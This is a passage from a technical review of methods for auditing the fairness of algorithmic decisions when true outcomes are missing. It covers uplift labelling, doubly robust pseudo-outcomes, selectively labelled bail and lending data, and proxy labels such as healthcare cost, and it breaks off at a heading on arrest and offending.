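The training procedure may have added another error. Only 2% to 25% of observations were profitable, so the researchers added artificial profitable examples until they made up half of the training data. Models trained this way overestimate the probability of profit unless someone corrects their predictions. Overestimates lower the scores of treated customers and raise those of untreated customers, which shifts the positive labels towards the untreated group.

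The lists also have the same length by design, so the number of false positives always equals the number of false negatives. If 25 people appear on both lists of 100, for example, 75 are only on the policy's list and 75 are only on the surrogate list. The audit therefore cannot show that a campaign was too large or too small. Even if an offer had no effect on anyone, the algorithm would still label K% of customers as people who should have received it. A company with a fixed budget might defend this by saying that the label means "among the best K% of customers to send an offer to", which is a reasonable target but a different one from "would benefit".

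### Doubly robust pseudo-outcomes

The surrogate scores are useful for estimating average effects. *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning* (Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues, 2017) calculates the same quantities and calls them imputed treatment effects. If the predictions are right, the scores average to the true effect. In the example with 1,000 people, they average 0.05 among both the treated and the untreated, which matches the five-point difference in response rates. Künzel and colleagues then train another model on the scores, which in effect averages them over similar people. Kadıoğlu and Michalský skip that step and turn each person's score into a label.

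Kadıoğlu and Michalský describe their method as a special case of doubly robust estimation, a technique that gives the right average if either of two models is right. That description is mistaken. Kennedy (2020), in *Optimal Doubly Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, points out that none of the methods Künzel and colleagues studied is doubly robust, and the surrogate scores share the reason: they ignore how likely each person was to receive the treatment. Kennedy's version uses that probability to construct a pseudo-outcome, a number for each person that averages to the treatment effect:

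φ = μ₁(X) − μ₀(X) + [D − π(X)] / [π(X)(1 − π(X))] × [Y − μ_D(X)]

Here D is 1 if the person received the treatment and 0 if not, Y is the recorded outcome, and π(X) is the probability that someone with characteristics X receives the treatment. μ₁(X) and μ₀(X) are the predicted outcomes with and without the treatment, and μ_D(X) is the prediction for the decision the person received. The first part of the formula is the predicted uplift. The second part corrects it using the difference between the recorded and predicted outcomes. This difference has more weight when the person received a decision that was unusual for someone with their characteristics.

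The average of φ equals the average treatment effect under three assumptions. The recorded outcome must be the potential outcome for the decision taken, no unrecorded factor can have influenced both the decision and the outcome, and every kind of person must have had some chance of each decision. The analyst also needs accurate treatment probabilities or accurate outcome predictions, but doesn't need both. *A Guide to Estimating Conditional Average Treatment Effects in Competing Risks Settings* (2026) restates this condition. Suppose the treatment model in the example predicts a response rate of 35% instead of 25%. The surrogate scores then average 0.14, almost three times the true effect. The pseudo-outcomes still average 0.05 because the analyst knows that everyone had a 10% chance of treatment.

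Kennedy recommends fitting the models on one part of the data and calculating the pseudo-outcomes on another. In a simulation where the treatment had no effect, subtracting one model's predictions from the other's produced a complicated pattern of false effects, while the doubly robust method gave estimates close to zero.

None of this makes φ a label for an individual. With correct predictions, the pseudo-outcomes in the example are:

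| Person | Number | Pseudo-outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Treated, responded | 25 | 7.55 |
| Untreated, did not respond | 720 | 0.27 |
| Untreated, responded | 180 | −0.84 |
| Treated, did not respond | 75 | −2.45 |

They average 0.05, but an individual effect can only be −1, 0 or 1. Ranking people by these numbers puts the same two kinds of people at the top as before, so the random policy again gets a true positive rate of 25% and a false positive rate of 8.3%. Double robustness protects the average against a bad model, but each person's number still depends on the treatment they received. *Multi-CATE* (2024) similarly notes that a pseudo-outcome is useful for estimating average effects but is not itself an outcome.

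In *Conformal Meta-learners for Predictive Inference of Individual Treatment Effects*, Alaa, Ahmad and van der Laan (2023) measured the difference between average and individual accuracy on two benchmarks with simulated outcomes, where every individual effect was known. They built intervals meant to contain 90% of those effects. Intervals based on imputed treatment effects contained only 65% on one benchmark and 27% on the other, even though the imputed effects produced the most accurate estimates of average effects of any method tested on the second benchmark. Intervals based on doubly robust pseudo-outcomes contained 96% and 99%, but on the second benchmark they were about 16 times as wide as those based on imputed effects.

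The requirement that everyone had some chance of each decision is hard to meet in practice. An uplift policy usually treats everyone above a cutoff and nobody below it, so π(X) is either 1 or 0 and the formula divides by zero. *CATE meets ML* (2021) warns that probabilities close to 0 or 1 can also produce very large pseudo-outcomes. The simplest remedy is to plan for the audit in advance by assigning a small share of offers by lottery, so that some people above the cutoff are refused and some below it receive offers.

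### How many people are persuadable

With a lottery, an auditor can estimate each group's average effect among the people a policy selects and among those it passes over. Calculating the true positive rate also requires the number of persuadables. All three populations below have response rates of 25% with treatment and 20% without it.

| Response type | Fewest persuadables | Outcomes unrelated | Most persuadables |
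|---|---|---|---|
| Persuadable | 5% | 20% | 25% |
| Sure thing | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| Lost cause | 75% | 60% | 55% |
| Do-not-disturb | 0% | 15% | 20% |

If p₁ and p₀ are the response rates with and without treatment, the share of persuadables is at least p₁ − p₀ (or zero if this difference is negative) and at most the smaller of p₁ and 1 − p₀. A larger trial would not narrow this range. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) explains that a randomised trial shows how outcomes are distributed in each arm, but not which treated and untreated outcomes belong to the same person.

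Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, describes a website test in which half of the users shown the old version click, as do half of those shown the new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have gained clicks from half of users and lost them from the other half. Kallus proves that data can determine the share of people a change harms only when, for almost every kind of person, at least one of the two outcomes is certain.

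Recorded characteristics can narrow the range, sometimes by a lot. Suppose a fifth of the people in the example are regular customers, of whom 95% buy with the offer and 90% buy without it. Among everyone else, 7.5% buy with the offer and 2.5% buy without it. At most 10% of the regulars can be persuadable, because the other 90% would buy anyway. At most 7.5% of the others can be persuadable, because only that many buy with the offer. The overall range shrinks from 5–25% to 5–8%.

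### Assuming that the treatment harms nobody

The range collapses to a single number if there are no do-not-disturbs. This is the monotone response assumption, under which the treatment helps a person or does nothing, but never makes their outcome worse. The share of persuadables then equals the average effect. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions*, use this to calculate error rates without labelling anyone. For each group:

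True positive rate = s × τ_selected / τ_all

False positive rate = s × (1 − τ_selected) / (1 − τ_all)

Here s is the share of the group that the policy selects, τ_selected is the average effect among those people, and τ_all is the average effect in the whole group. For the random policy, s is 0.10 and both effects are 0.05, so both rates are 10%, as they should be.

Kadıoğlu and Michalský's method does not assume a monotone response, which they count as an advantage. But it also does not estimate how many people are persuadable, because it fixes the share of positive labels at K% in advance. Kallus and Zhou's approach covers randomised trials, and also other data if the recorded characteristics account for who received the treatment, although Kadıoğlu and Michalský say it works only for randomised trials.

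Whether the assumption is plausible depends on the intervention. Kallus and Zhou consider it defensible for benefits such as job training. It is harder to defend in marketing, where do-not-disturbs are a recognized group. Data can refute the assumption but not confirm it. If a treatment lowers the average outcome in any subgroup, it must harm someone there, but a positive average effect can still hide harm to some people.

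Even small violations of the assumption that the treatment harms nobody can matter. Suppose a policy selects 20% of a group, and the average effect is 15 percentage points among the people selected and 5 points among the rest. If the treatment harms nobody, the true positive rate is 0.03/0.07 = 43%. If it could harm up to 5% of people with any given set of characteristics, the rate could be between 27% and 50% under Kallus and Zhou's formulas.

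They applied these methods to a French trial with about 7,950 job-seekers, where a public training and counselling programme raised employment by only 2.3 percentage points on average. Because so few people benefited, the ranges for the true positive rate were wide. Policies that chose people by predicted effect showed little or no gap by nationality or gender, but there did seem to be a gap by age. Among the people who would benefit, those over 26 were up to 10 percentage points less likely to be offered the programme than younger people.

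Later work looks for assumptions weaker than "no harm at all". Wu and colleagues ask how strongly the two potential outcomes are correlated among people with the same characteristics. If ρ is that correlation, the share of people harmed is

p₀(1 − p₁) − ρ√[p₀(1 − p₀)p₁(1 − p₁)].

It is often reasonable to assume a positive correlation, because a patient in good general health tends to do better with or without treatment. In the example with response rates of 25% and 20%, assuming that ρ is at least zero lowers the maximum share harmed from 20% to 15%. If an expert also believes that ρ is at most 0.5, the minimum share harmed rises from zero to 6.3%, even though the average effect is positive. The share harmed reaches zero only when ρ is about 0.87, the highest value these response rates allow.

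Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, question the monotone response assumption for another reason. They consider outcomes that remain partly random even after every cause is fixed. Whether someone buys a coffee on a given day may be one such outcome. An offer could raise everyone's chance of buying, yet some people who would have bought without it would, by chance, not buy with it. This could be ruled out only if each person were either certain to buy with the offer or certain not to buy without it.

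One proposal is to assume only that the treatment never lowers anyone's probability of a good outcome. In a worked example, 49% of patients recover with treatment and 21% without it, so between 28% and 49% benefit and up to 21% are harmed. With added records of what happened when patients chose their own treatment, this assumption narrows the ranges to 28–39.5% and 0–11.5%.

Some statisticians think that individual harm of this kind should not affect decisions. Watson and Beckers describe a dispute in medicine in which Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn defend treating patients whenever the average effect is positive. An auditor who agrees could replace "would benefit" with "belongs to a kind of person who benefits on average", which a trial can estimate. The label would then depend on which characteristics someone chose to record. Kallus and Zhou show that even a policy based on the true average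 effects can miss more of the persuadables in one group than in another if the recorded characteristics predict response less well for the first. An audit against the average-based label would count the refusals of those people as correct.

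## Recovering outcomes for people whom past decisions excluded

Court and lending records lack outcomes for some people, because a detained defendant cannot miss a court date and a refused applicant cannot default. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) call such records selectively labelled in *The Selective Labels Problem*. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the same decision system that people want to improve.

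In this section, a defendant has misconduct potential (Y* = 1) if they would miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime before trial, supposing a judge released them. (Arrest is itself a flawed measure of offending, which is a separate problem.)

### Why released cases alone mislead

The obvious shortcut is to audit the policy only on released defendants. In the invented example below, each group contains 100 people who would commit misconduct if released, and the policy flags 60 of those 100 as high risk.

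| Group | Flagged, among those the judges detained | Flagged, among those the judges released | True positive rate, everyone | True positive rate, released only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 of 20 | 42 of 80 | 60% | 53% |
| B | 54 of 60 | 6 of 40 | 60% | 15% |

The policy treats the groups identically, but the released cases show a gap of 38 percentage points. Judges detained more people in group B, and the policy's risk ratings mostly matched theirs, so most of its correct warnings in that group concern people with no recorded outcome. With other patterns of detention, using only released cases could hide a real gap.

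*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) points out that the records show what a policy would have prevented by detaining someone whom a judge released, but not what would have happened if it had released someone whom a judge detained. The methods below for filling this gap begin with those that make the strongest assumptions about detained people.

### Imputing from similar released cases

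The simplest way to fill in missing outcomes is to give each detained defendant the average outcome of released defendants with similar files. Kleinberg and colleagues did this with records of 758,027 New York City defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. They used separate parts of the data to train the risk model, impute missing outcomes and test the results, so that the model could not benefit from errors it shared with the imputations. They estimated that releasing defendants in order of predicted risk could cut failures to appear in court (the "crime" in their main analysis) by about 25% with no change in the number jailed, or cut jailing by about 42% with no increase in failures to appear.

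Imputing outcomes for detained defendants from released defendants with the same file works only if the file records everything relevant about who was released. Judges also see defendants in person, and may detain someone because of behavior that no database records. If they interpret that behavior well, detained defendants are riskier than released ones with the same file, and imputation underestimates their risk.

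Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether the information judges had beyond the case file improved their decisions. They trained a model to predict each judge's decisions from the file, then ranked defendants for release by those predictions. This "predicted judge" outperformed the real judges by a wide margin, which suggests that the judges' departures from their usual pattern were mostly noise. The estimated gains also stayed qualitatively similar under fairly extreme assumptions about unrecorded factors. Neither result would automatically apply to other decision-makers, such as doctors who examine patients at length.

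Imputation also needs similar cases with observed outcomes. If judges always detain people with a certain kind of file, no such cases exist, and the model has to extrapolate from people with different files.

### Using cases on which experts agree

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes using the experts' own judgement to fill in some of the missing outcomes. An analyst trains a model to predict the human decision, which the records always contain. Where the predicted chance of release or investigation is below a small threshold ε, the analyst assumes that the experts were right and uses their decision as the label. The analyst can then apply ordinary corrections for missing data to the remaining cases, provided that no unrecorded factor influenced both the decision and the outcome.

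The researchers tried this on records from the child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using the first referral for each of 47,305 children and setting ε at 0.05. The outcome was foster care placement within 730 days of the call. The extra labels made almost no difference to overall performance, because workers confidently screened out very few calls. The researchers then altered the data so that workers screened out many more cases, always correctly. A model trained only on observed outcomes now failed badly on the screened-out children, and tests on screened-in cases did not reveal this failure.

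Most agencies record one expert's decision per case, so nobody can directly observe whether experts agree. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) infers agreement by checking whether a confident prediction of the expert decision rests on many experts' past decisions or on those of only a few. When experts agree, the method can also replace a recorded outcome, such as removal from home, with their decision, since some children need help even though the agency will never remove them.

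These labels can make an audit circular. If every loan officer refuses applicants from one neighbourhood, the rule labels all those applicants as people who would default, and a policy that also refuses them gets a perfect score there. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that consistent decisions may come from shared bias and that the data alone cannot rule this out. Decisions can also be consistent because of a legal rule. For example, New Hampshire may deny pre-trial release to people arrested for murder, but such a denial is little evidence of whether a particular defendant would have come to court. The labels are safest where experts have good evidence and regularly learn how their decisions turned out.

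### Modelling the past decision maker

A detention can itself be evidence about what the judge saw. Laine, Hyttinen and Mathioudakis (2020), in *Evaluating Decision Makers over Selectively Labelled Data*, use this to estimate the missing outcomes. Their model has two equations:

P(released) = logistic(α_j + γ_X x + γ_Z z)

P(good outcome if released) = logistic(α_Y + β_X x + β_Z z)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. Here x summarises the recorded facts, z is a hidden factor that only the judge saw, and α_j is the leniency of judge j. For each detained defendant, the method estimates which values of z are likely given the recorded facts, the detention and the judge's leniency. It then averages the predicted outcome over those values.

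To see why leniency matters, suppose that half of all defendants with identical files have a warning sign that the files don't record. If released, 60% of those with the sign would commit misconduct, compared with 10% of the others. Two judges hear equal numbers of cases. The lenient judge detains 40% of people with the sign and 10% of those without it, while the strict judge detains 80% and 40%.

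| Source of the estimate | Estimated chance of misconduct |
|---|---|
| Copied from released defendants with the same file | 27% |
| Detained by the strict judge | 43% |
| Detained by the lenient judge | 50% |

Detention by a lenient judge is a stronger sign of risk than detention by a strict one, because a lenient judge rarely detains anyone without a reason. Copying outcomes from released defendants to detained ones ignores this difference.

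The strength of the hidden sign is known in the example, but in practice the method has to infer it from the shape of the two equations and from prior assumptions about the coefficients, which Laine and colleagues need for the model to have a unique solution. They also assume that all judges weigh x and z in the same way and differ only in leniency.

### Contraction

Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced contraction, which avoids modelling hidden factors by using the cases of the most lenient decision maker, who leaves the fewest outcomes missing. It works only if courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, so that every judge sees a similar mix of defendants.

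Suppose the most lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and an auditor wants to evaluate a policy that would release 70%.

1. Rank the 90 released defendants by the policy's risk score.
2. Remove the 20 with the highest scores. Together with the 10 whom the judge detained, this makes 30 detentions.
3. Count the misconduct among the remaining 70. If 14 of them committed misconduct, the policy's failure rate is 14/100 = 14%.

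If a stricter judge also released 70 of 100 defendants and 18 of those released committed misconduct, the policy would have done better than the judge at the same release rate.

The calculation assumes that the policy would also have detained the 10 people the judge detained. Suppose it would have released four of them and instead detained four more of the 90 the judge released, two of whom committed misconduct. The failure rate could then be between 12% and 16%, depending on how many of the four people with no recorded outcome would have committed misconduct. Contraction also cannot evaluate a policy that releases more than 90% of people, and it uses no other judge's cases.

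Kleinberg and colleagues applied similar reasoning to groups of judges. Compared with the most lenient fifth, stricter judges jailed an extra 13.0% of defendants and reduced crime by 18.7%. Detaining people in order of predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction while jailing only an extra 6.3%. This comparison needs no imputed outcomes, because it starts from the people whom lenient judges released and only adds detentions.

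The failure rate has the wrong denominator for a fairness audit. It divides by all defendants, while an error rate divides by only those who would commit misconduct if released. Some of those defendants are among the 10 whom even the lenient judge detained, so their outcomes were not observed.

### Approving a random slice

A lender can obtain the missing outcomes by approving some of the applicants it would normally refuse. Suppose there are 2,000 such applicants, the lender approves 100 of them by lottery, and 30 of those default. Each of the 100 represents 20 of the 2,000, so the lender estimates that 600 would default if it approved them all. Unrecorded factors do not bias this estimate, because the applicants are chosen at random.

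Estimating the default rate precisely can be expensive. With 100 approvals, the margin of error on the 30% default rate is about nine percentage points either way, and it would be wider for each group separately. If a default costs the lender $4,000 and a repaid loan earns $500, the experiment loses $85,000. The lender can reduce the loss by giving applicants near the cutoff a higher chance of approval, then correct for the unequal chances by weighting each outcome by one divided by that applicant's chance of approval. However, if the riskiest applicants have no chance of approval, their outcomes stay missing.

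*Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) studies how to balance this cost of learning against better decisions later. When applicants have no distinguishing features, the best policy approves cases above a threshold and raises it as labels accumulate. That suits a lender maximising its long-run return, but an auditor who wants to know about wrongful refusals needs the lottery to continue among people below the threshold.

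The ethics of randomizing decisions depend on who bears the risk. *Active Learning for Decision-Making from Imbalanced Observational Data* (2019) notes that it is generally unethical to experiment on one patient to improve another's treatment. Approving a loan at random gives the applicant something they asked for, but may leave them with a debt they cannot repay. Releasing a defendant at random benefits the defendant, but may endanger someone who never agreed to take part. Randomizing is easiest to defend when the decision maker is unsure which option is better and the possible harm is small and reversible.

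### Extending the trend to full release

If a court assigned cases at random, a judge who released everyone would produce the same data as a random experiment. New York has no such judge, so *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) estimates what that judge's records would contain by extending the trend across real judges.

They first reduce the problem to a few averages. For defendants of race r, let μ_r be the share with misconduct potential, ρ_r the share who have misconduct potential and whom the policy would release, and t_r the share whom the policy would release. Then:

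Release rate among defendants with misconduct potential = ρ_r / μ_r

Release rate among the others = (t_r − ρ_r) / (1 − μ_r)

The auditor can calculate t_r from the files. Only μ and ρ depend on missing outcomes, so comparing two races requires estimating four unknown numbers, called moments, with one μ and one ρ for each race.

To estimate them, the auditor calculates three figures for each judge, separately by the defendants' race. In this invented example, all the defendants are of one race.

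| Judge | Release rate | Released defendants who committed misconduct | Released defendants who committed misconduct and whom the policy would release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 20% | 16% |
| 2 | 80% | 24% | 17% |
| 3 | 90% | 28% | 18% |
| Trend extended to full release | 100% | μ = 32% | ρ = 19% |

The policy would therefore release 19/32, or 59%, of defendants with misconduct potential. An auditor who pooled the released cases would have estimated 70%, assuming equal caseloads.

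Arnold and colleagues used 595,186 New York City cases from November 2008 to November 2013, which the courts had assigned to 268 judges. They audited a machine learning model that did not use race, setting its threshold to release 73% of defendants, the same share as the judges released. Because assignment was close to random only within a given court and period, they adjusted for both. They fitted a flexible line for each race, giving more weight to judges whose figures were more precise.

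| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share with misconduct potential, μ | 0.346 | 0.436 |
| Share with misconduct potential whom the policy would release, ρ | 0.226 | 0.213 |
| Release rate among those with misconduct potential, ρ/μ | 65% | 49% |

Among defendants who would commit misconduct, the policy would release about 65% of white people and 49% of Black people. If "high risk" is the positive decision, the true positive rates are 35% and 51%, respectively. Among defendants who would not commit misconduct, the published figures imply a gap in release rates of only about two points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. An audit that compared only this second group would have missed most of the disparity.

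Arnold and colleagues combine the two gaps, weighting each by the share of defendants it applies to. The policy's release rate would be 7.9 percentage points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same misconduct potential, about three quarters of the raw gap of 10.4 points.

The method works without labeling individuals, so it avoids the errors that arose when the uplift method turned average effects into personal labels. However, it cannot identify which detained defendants would have come to court, so an auditor cannot use it to find the people whom the policy treated wrongly. The auditor also has to repeat the extrapolation for every new subgroup.

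The naive estimate, based on released defendants alone, was only 1.2 points lower than the corrected one, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Arnold and colleagues conclude that selection could distort the result only slightly in this setting. Their finding is useful evidence about New York, where judges released nearly three quarters of defendants, but much weaker evidence about a lender that refuses most applicants.

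The task is easier when the policy under audit is the judges' own decisions. Every defendant the judges released has an outcome, so an auditor can calculate ρ directly and needs to extrapolate only μ. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) found that New York judges' release rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants. By the paper's most conservative estimate, 4.2 points of this gap remained between white and Black defendants with the same misconduct potential.

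### Testing the assumptions

Random assignment is the easiest assumption to check, because if it holds, judges who sit in the same court at the same time should see similar defendants. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, confirm this for every characteristic they could observe.

The method also assumes that judges affect misconduct only by deciding whom to release. But people who post bail have a financial incentive to come to court, as Liu and colleagues note. Two judges with the same release rate could therefore produce different misconduct rates if one demands bail and the other releases people without it. Arnold and colleagues cite earlier studies in support of the assumption, but an auditor elsewhere would have to examine local practice.

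Judges may also differ in skill. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an invented example with 600 negligent and 400 careful people. One judge finds liable 95% of the negligent people and 5% of the careful people, or 59% overall. Another finds liable 55% and 45%, or 51% overall. The first judge looks stricter but is much less likely to find a careful person liable, so the overall rate does not rank the judges from lenient to strict.

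Differences in judges' skill affect each method differently. The model from Laine and colleagues assumes there are none. Contraction gives the policy credit for the lenient judge's detentions, even if that judge relied on information the policy would not have. Kleinberg and colleagues checked whether New York's most lenient judges were unusually good at screening out dangerous defendants and found no sign that they were.

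An advantage of Arnold and colleagues' method is that it does not require judges to agree about who is riskiest. But differences in judges' skill can still distort the trend it extrapolates. Suppose judge 3 in the earlier example is especially perceptive, so that 26% of the people that judge releases commit misconduct instead of 28%. A straight line fitted to the judges' rates then gives a misconduct rate of 29% at full release, although the true rate is still 32%. With ρ unchanged, the estimated release rate among people with misconduct potential rises from 59% to 65%.

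This error shrinks as judges get closer to releasing everyone, because fewer outcomes are missing. If a judge releases 90% of defendants and 28% of those commit misconduct, the share of the whole caseload with misconduct potential must be between 25% and 35%. If the judge releases only half, with the same misconduct rate, the range is 14% to 64%, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the shape of the line. In New York, some judges released 85% or more. Arnold and colleagues got similar results with several ways of drawing the line, but such checks cannot show what happens at release rates above the most lenient judge's.

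One attempt to avoid extrapolation uses judge assignment as an instrumental variable, a source of variation in decisions that is unrelated to the defendants. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) calls contraction a heuristic and derives an exact formula instead. For people with the same recorded characteristics, the formula divides the change in misconduct across judges by the change in the release rate. If all defendants in the three-judge example had the same recorded characteristics, misconduct would rise from 14% of judge 1's whole caseload to 25.2% of judge 3's, while the release rate rises by 20 points. The formula gives 0.112/0.20 = 56%, far above the 32% from the trend.

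The 56% figure is for the extra defendants whom a more lenient judge releases. It applies to everyone only if the unrecorded factors that make a decision depend on the judge are unrelated to misconduct. That condition is implausible in bail, where the people judges disagree about are unlikely to be typical. Chen and colleagues call the conditions for an exact answer overly strong, and also derive bounds that do not need them.

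Arnold and colleagues suggest that their approach could work for employers, benefits examiners and doctors if cases are assigned to them more or less at random and the outcome can be measured for the people they select. Many organisations, however, have no variation in leniency. A bank that applies one automated cutoff to everybody has no lenient loan officer whose decisions it can learn from, so approving some applicants by lottery may be its only way to learn about those far below the cutoff.

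### Building and comparing policies with missing outcomes

The same averages can help build a fairer policy. Arnold and colleagues (2024) consider risk scores that are weighted sums of recorded facts. Suppose Black defendants have more prior convictions than white defendants with the same misconduct potential, perhaps because of past policing. A score that puts positive weight on convictions will then rate Black defendants as riskier. The total disparity is the sum of each input's weight times its racial gap among people with equal misconduct potential.

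The remedy is to subtract that gap from each input before fitting the score. Measuring the gap requires averages that relate misconduct potential to race and to each input, which can again be estimated by extending the trend across judges. In New York, a conventional score was 2.5 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same misconduct potential. The adjusted score removed this difference, and its mean squared error was 12.1% lower.

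Two separate corrections produced these gains. Accounting for the missing outcomes alone reduced the error by about 12.5% but barely changed the racial gap, which disappeared only after the researchers adjusted the inputs. The accuracy figures warrant some caution because they were calculated from the same extrapolated averages used to build the score, so an error in the trend would also make the measured improvement wrong. Using race to adjust the inputs may also create a legal problem in the United States, where the adjusted score could count as disparate treatment.

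*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, by Liu, Molinari and Velez, examines what an auditor can establish without assuming anything about how past decision makers chose. It studies the fairness-accuracy frontier, the set of policies that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. Accuracy is measured by each group's share of wrong decisions, and fairness by the gap in selection rates between groups. A policy below the frontier is hard to defend, because an alternative could make fewer errors for both groups without widening the gap.

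Their main method is to assume that the existing policy was right about every person with no outcome, which fills in the missing labels in the way most favourable to that policy. Suppose a policy flags all 100 people with a certain kind of file as high risk. Judges released 80 of them, and 20 of those released committed misconduct.

| Assumption about the 20 detained people | Errors if the policy flags everyone | Errors if it flags nobody |
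|---|---|---|
| All would commit misconduct | 60 | 40 |
| None would commit misconduct | 80 | 20 |

Flagging nobody is more accurate than the existing policy even under the assumption that most favours that policy, so it is more accurate whatever the truth is. If judges had released only 55 people, and 20 of them had committed misconduct, the existing policy would make 35 errors under its most favourable assumption while flagging nobody would make 65, and the auditor could not tell which was more accurate.

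Liu, Molinari and Velez prove that this reasoning works for whole policies. If the existing policy is below the frontier even under the assumption about missing labels that favours it most, a single alternative reduces errors in both groups for every possible set of missing labels, without widening the gap in selection rates. The proof requires some recorded outcomes of both kinds for almost every type of case, so it does not cover people whom judges always detain. It also measures fairness by selection rates, which can be calculated without labels. For other measures, such as gaps in true positive rates, the paper gives an exact frontier only if the recorded facts fully explain whose outcomes are missing, which simple imputation also assumes.

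## Using a measurable outcome in place of need, merit or offending

Lotteries and lenient judges can supply outcomes that are missing for some people, but they do not help when nobody records the right outcome for anyone. Hospitals do not record need, employers do not record merit, and the police know about only some offences. An auditor therefore has to use a proxy, such as a medical bill, a performance rating or an arrest.

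A proxy outcome comes at the end of a chain of events, and people can drop out at each step.

| Ideal label | Proxy outcome | What makes a case positive | Who the proxy can misclassify |
|---|---|---|---|
| High medical need | High healthcare cost | The patient seeks care, receives it and someone bills for it | Sick people who rarely see a doctor |
| Reoffending | Re-arrest | The police learn of an offence and arrest the person | Offenders in lightly policed areas |
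| Merit as an employee | A good rating | Someone hires the person and a supervisor rates them highly | Good workers whom the supervisor undervalues |
| Benefit fraud | An incorrect claim | Someone reviews the claim and finds a mistake | Claimants who made honest mistakes |

For an audit that compares groups, two conditions matter more than the proxy's overall accuracy. Among people with the same ideal label, the proxy should be wrong about equally often in each group, and its errors should be unrelated to the policy's decisions. The second condition usually fails when developers trained the policy on the same proxy, because the policy then learns to reproduce the proxy's mistakes.

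An audit can become circular when it uses past decisions as a proxy for merit. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) notes that evaluations of hiring algorithms often use earlier hiring decisions as the proxy for success. An admissions algorithm at St George's Medical School learned from past decisions to screen out women and racial minorities, and an audit that treated those decisions as correct would have rated it highly.

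### Healthcare cost and medical need

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited a commercial algorithm that American hospitals use to choose patients for care management programmes. These programmes provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments for people with complex needs. By industry estimates, algorithms of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

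The algorithm takes a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, and predicts their total medical costs the following year. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of scores for its programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

The researchers obtained scores for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015 and linked the scores to health records. Their main measure of health was the number of active chronic conditions. They also used test results that show how severe a disease is, such as blood pressure and blood sugar.

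| Comparison at similar scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Black and white patients with the same score had almost the same costs, but Black patients were in worse health. At the cutoff for automatic identification, they had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score. They also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure across the range of scores.

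The two results differ because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' costs were $1,801 a year lower. Their costs were lower for surgery and specialists but higher for emergency care and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers point to other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, and to distrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors. Black patients had higher average costs overall, at $8,442 against $7,540, because they had more illnesses to treat, so comparing averages alone would not have revealed the lower spending.

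The paper gives two estimates of how a different label would change who gets help. The better-known one comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the simulation used patients' actual health in the year the score was meant to predict, and no algorithm could have had that data in advance.

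For a more realistic estimate, the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each model.

| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
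| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Any of these labels would be defensible, and each model predicted the other models' outcomes reasonably well. Yet switching from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues call this kind of problem label choice bias.

Doctors' judgement corrected little of the racial disparity. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

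The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it then tried predicting an index that combined health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

This audit found the problem because the researchers had a second, better surrogate that did not come from billing. An audit against cost, the industry's usual measure, would have missed it. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost.

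The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect label, since a patient needs to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. That weakness probably strengthens the finding, because if Black patients had more undiagnosed illness, the true gap in health at each score was even wider. A more serious limitation is that neither measure shows who would benefit from the programme. Hospitals assume that the sickest patients benefit most, and the audit relies on the same assumption.

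### Arrest and offending

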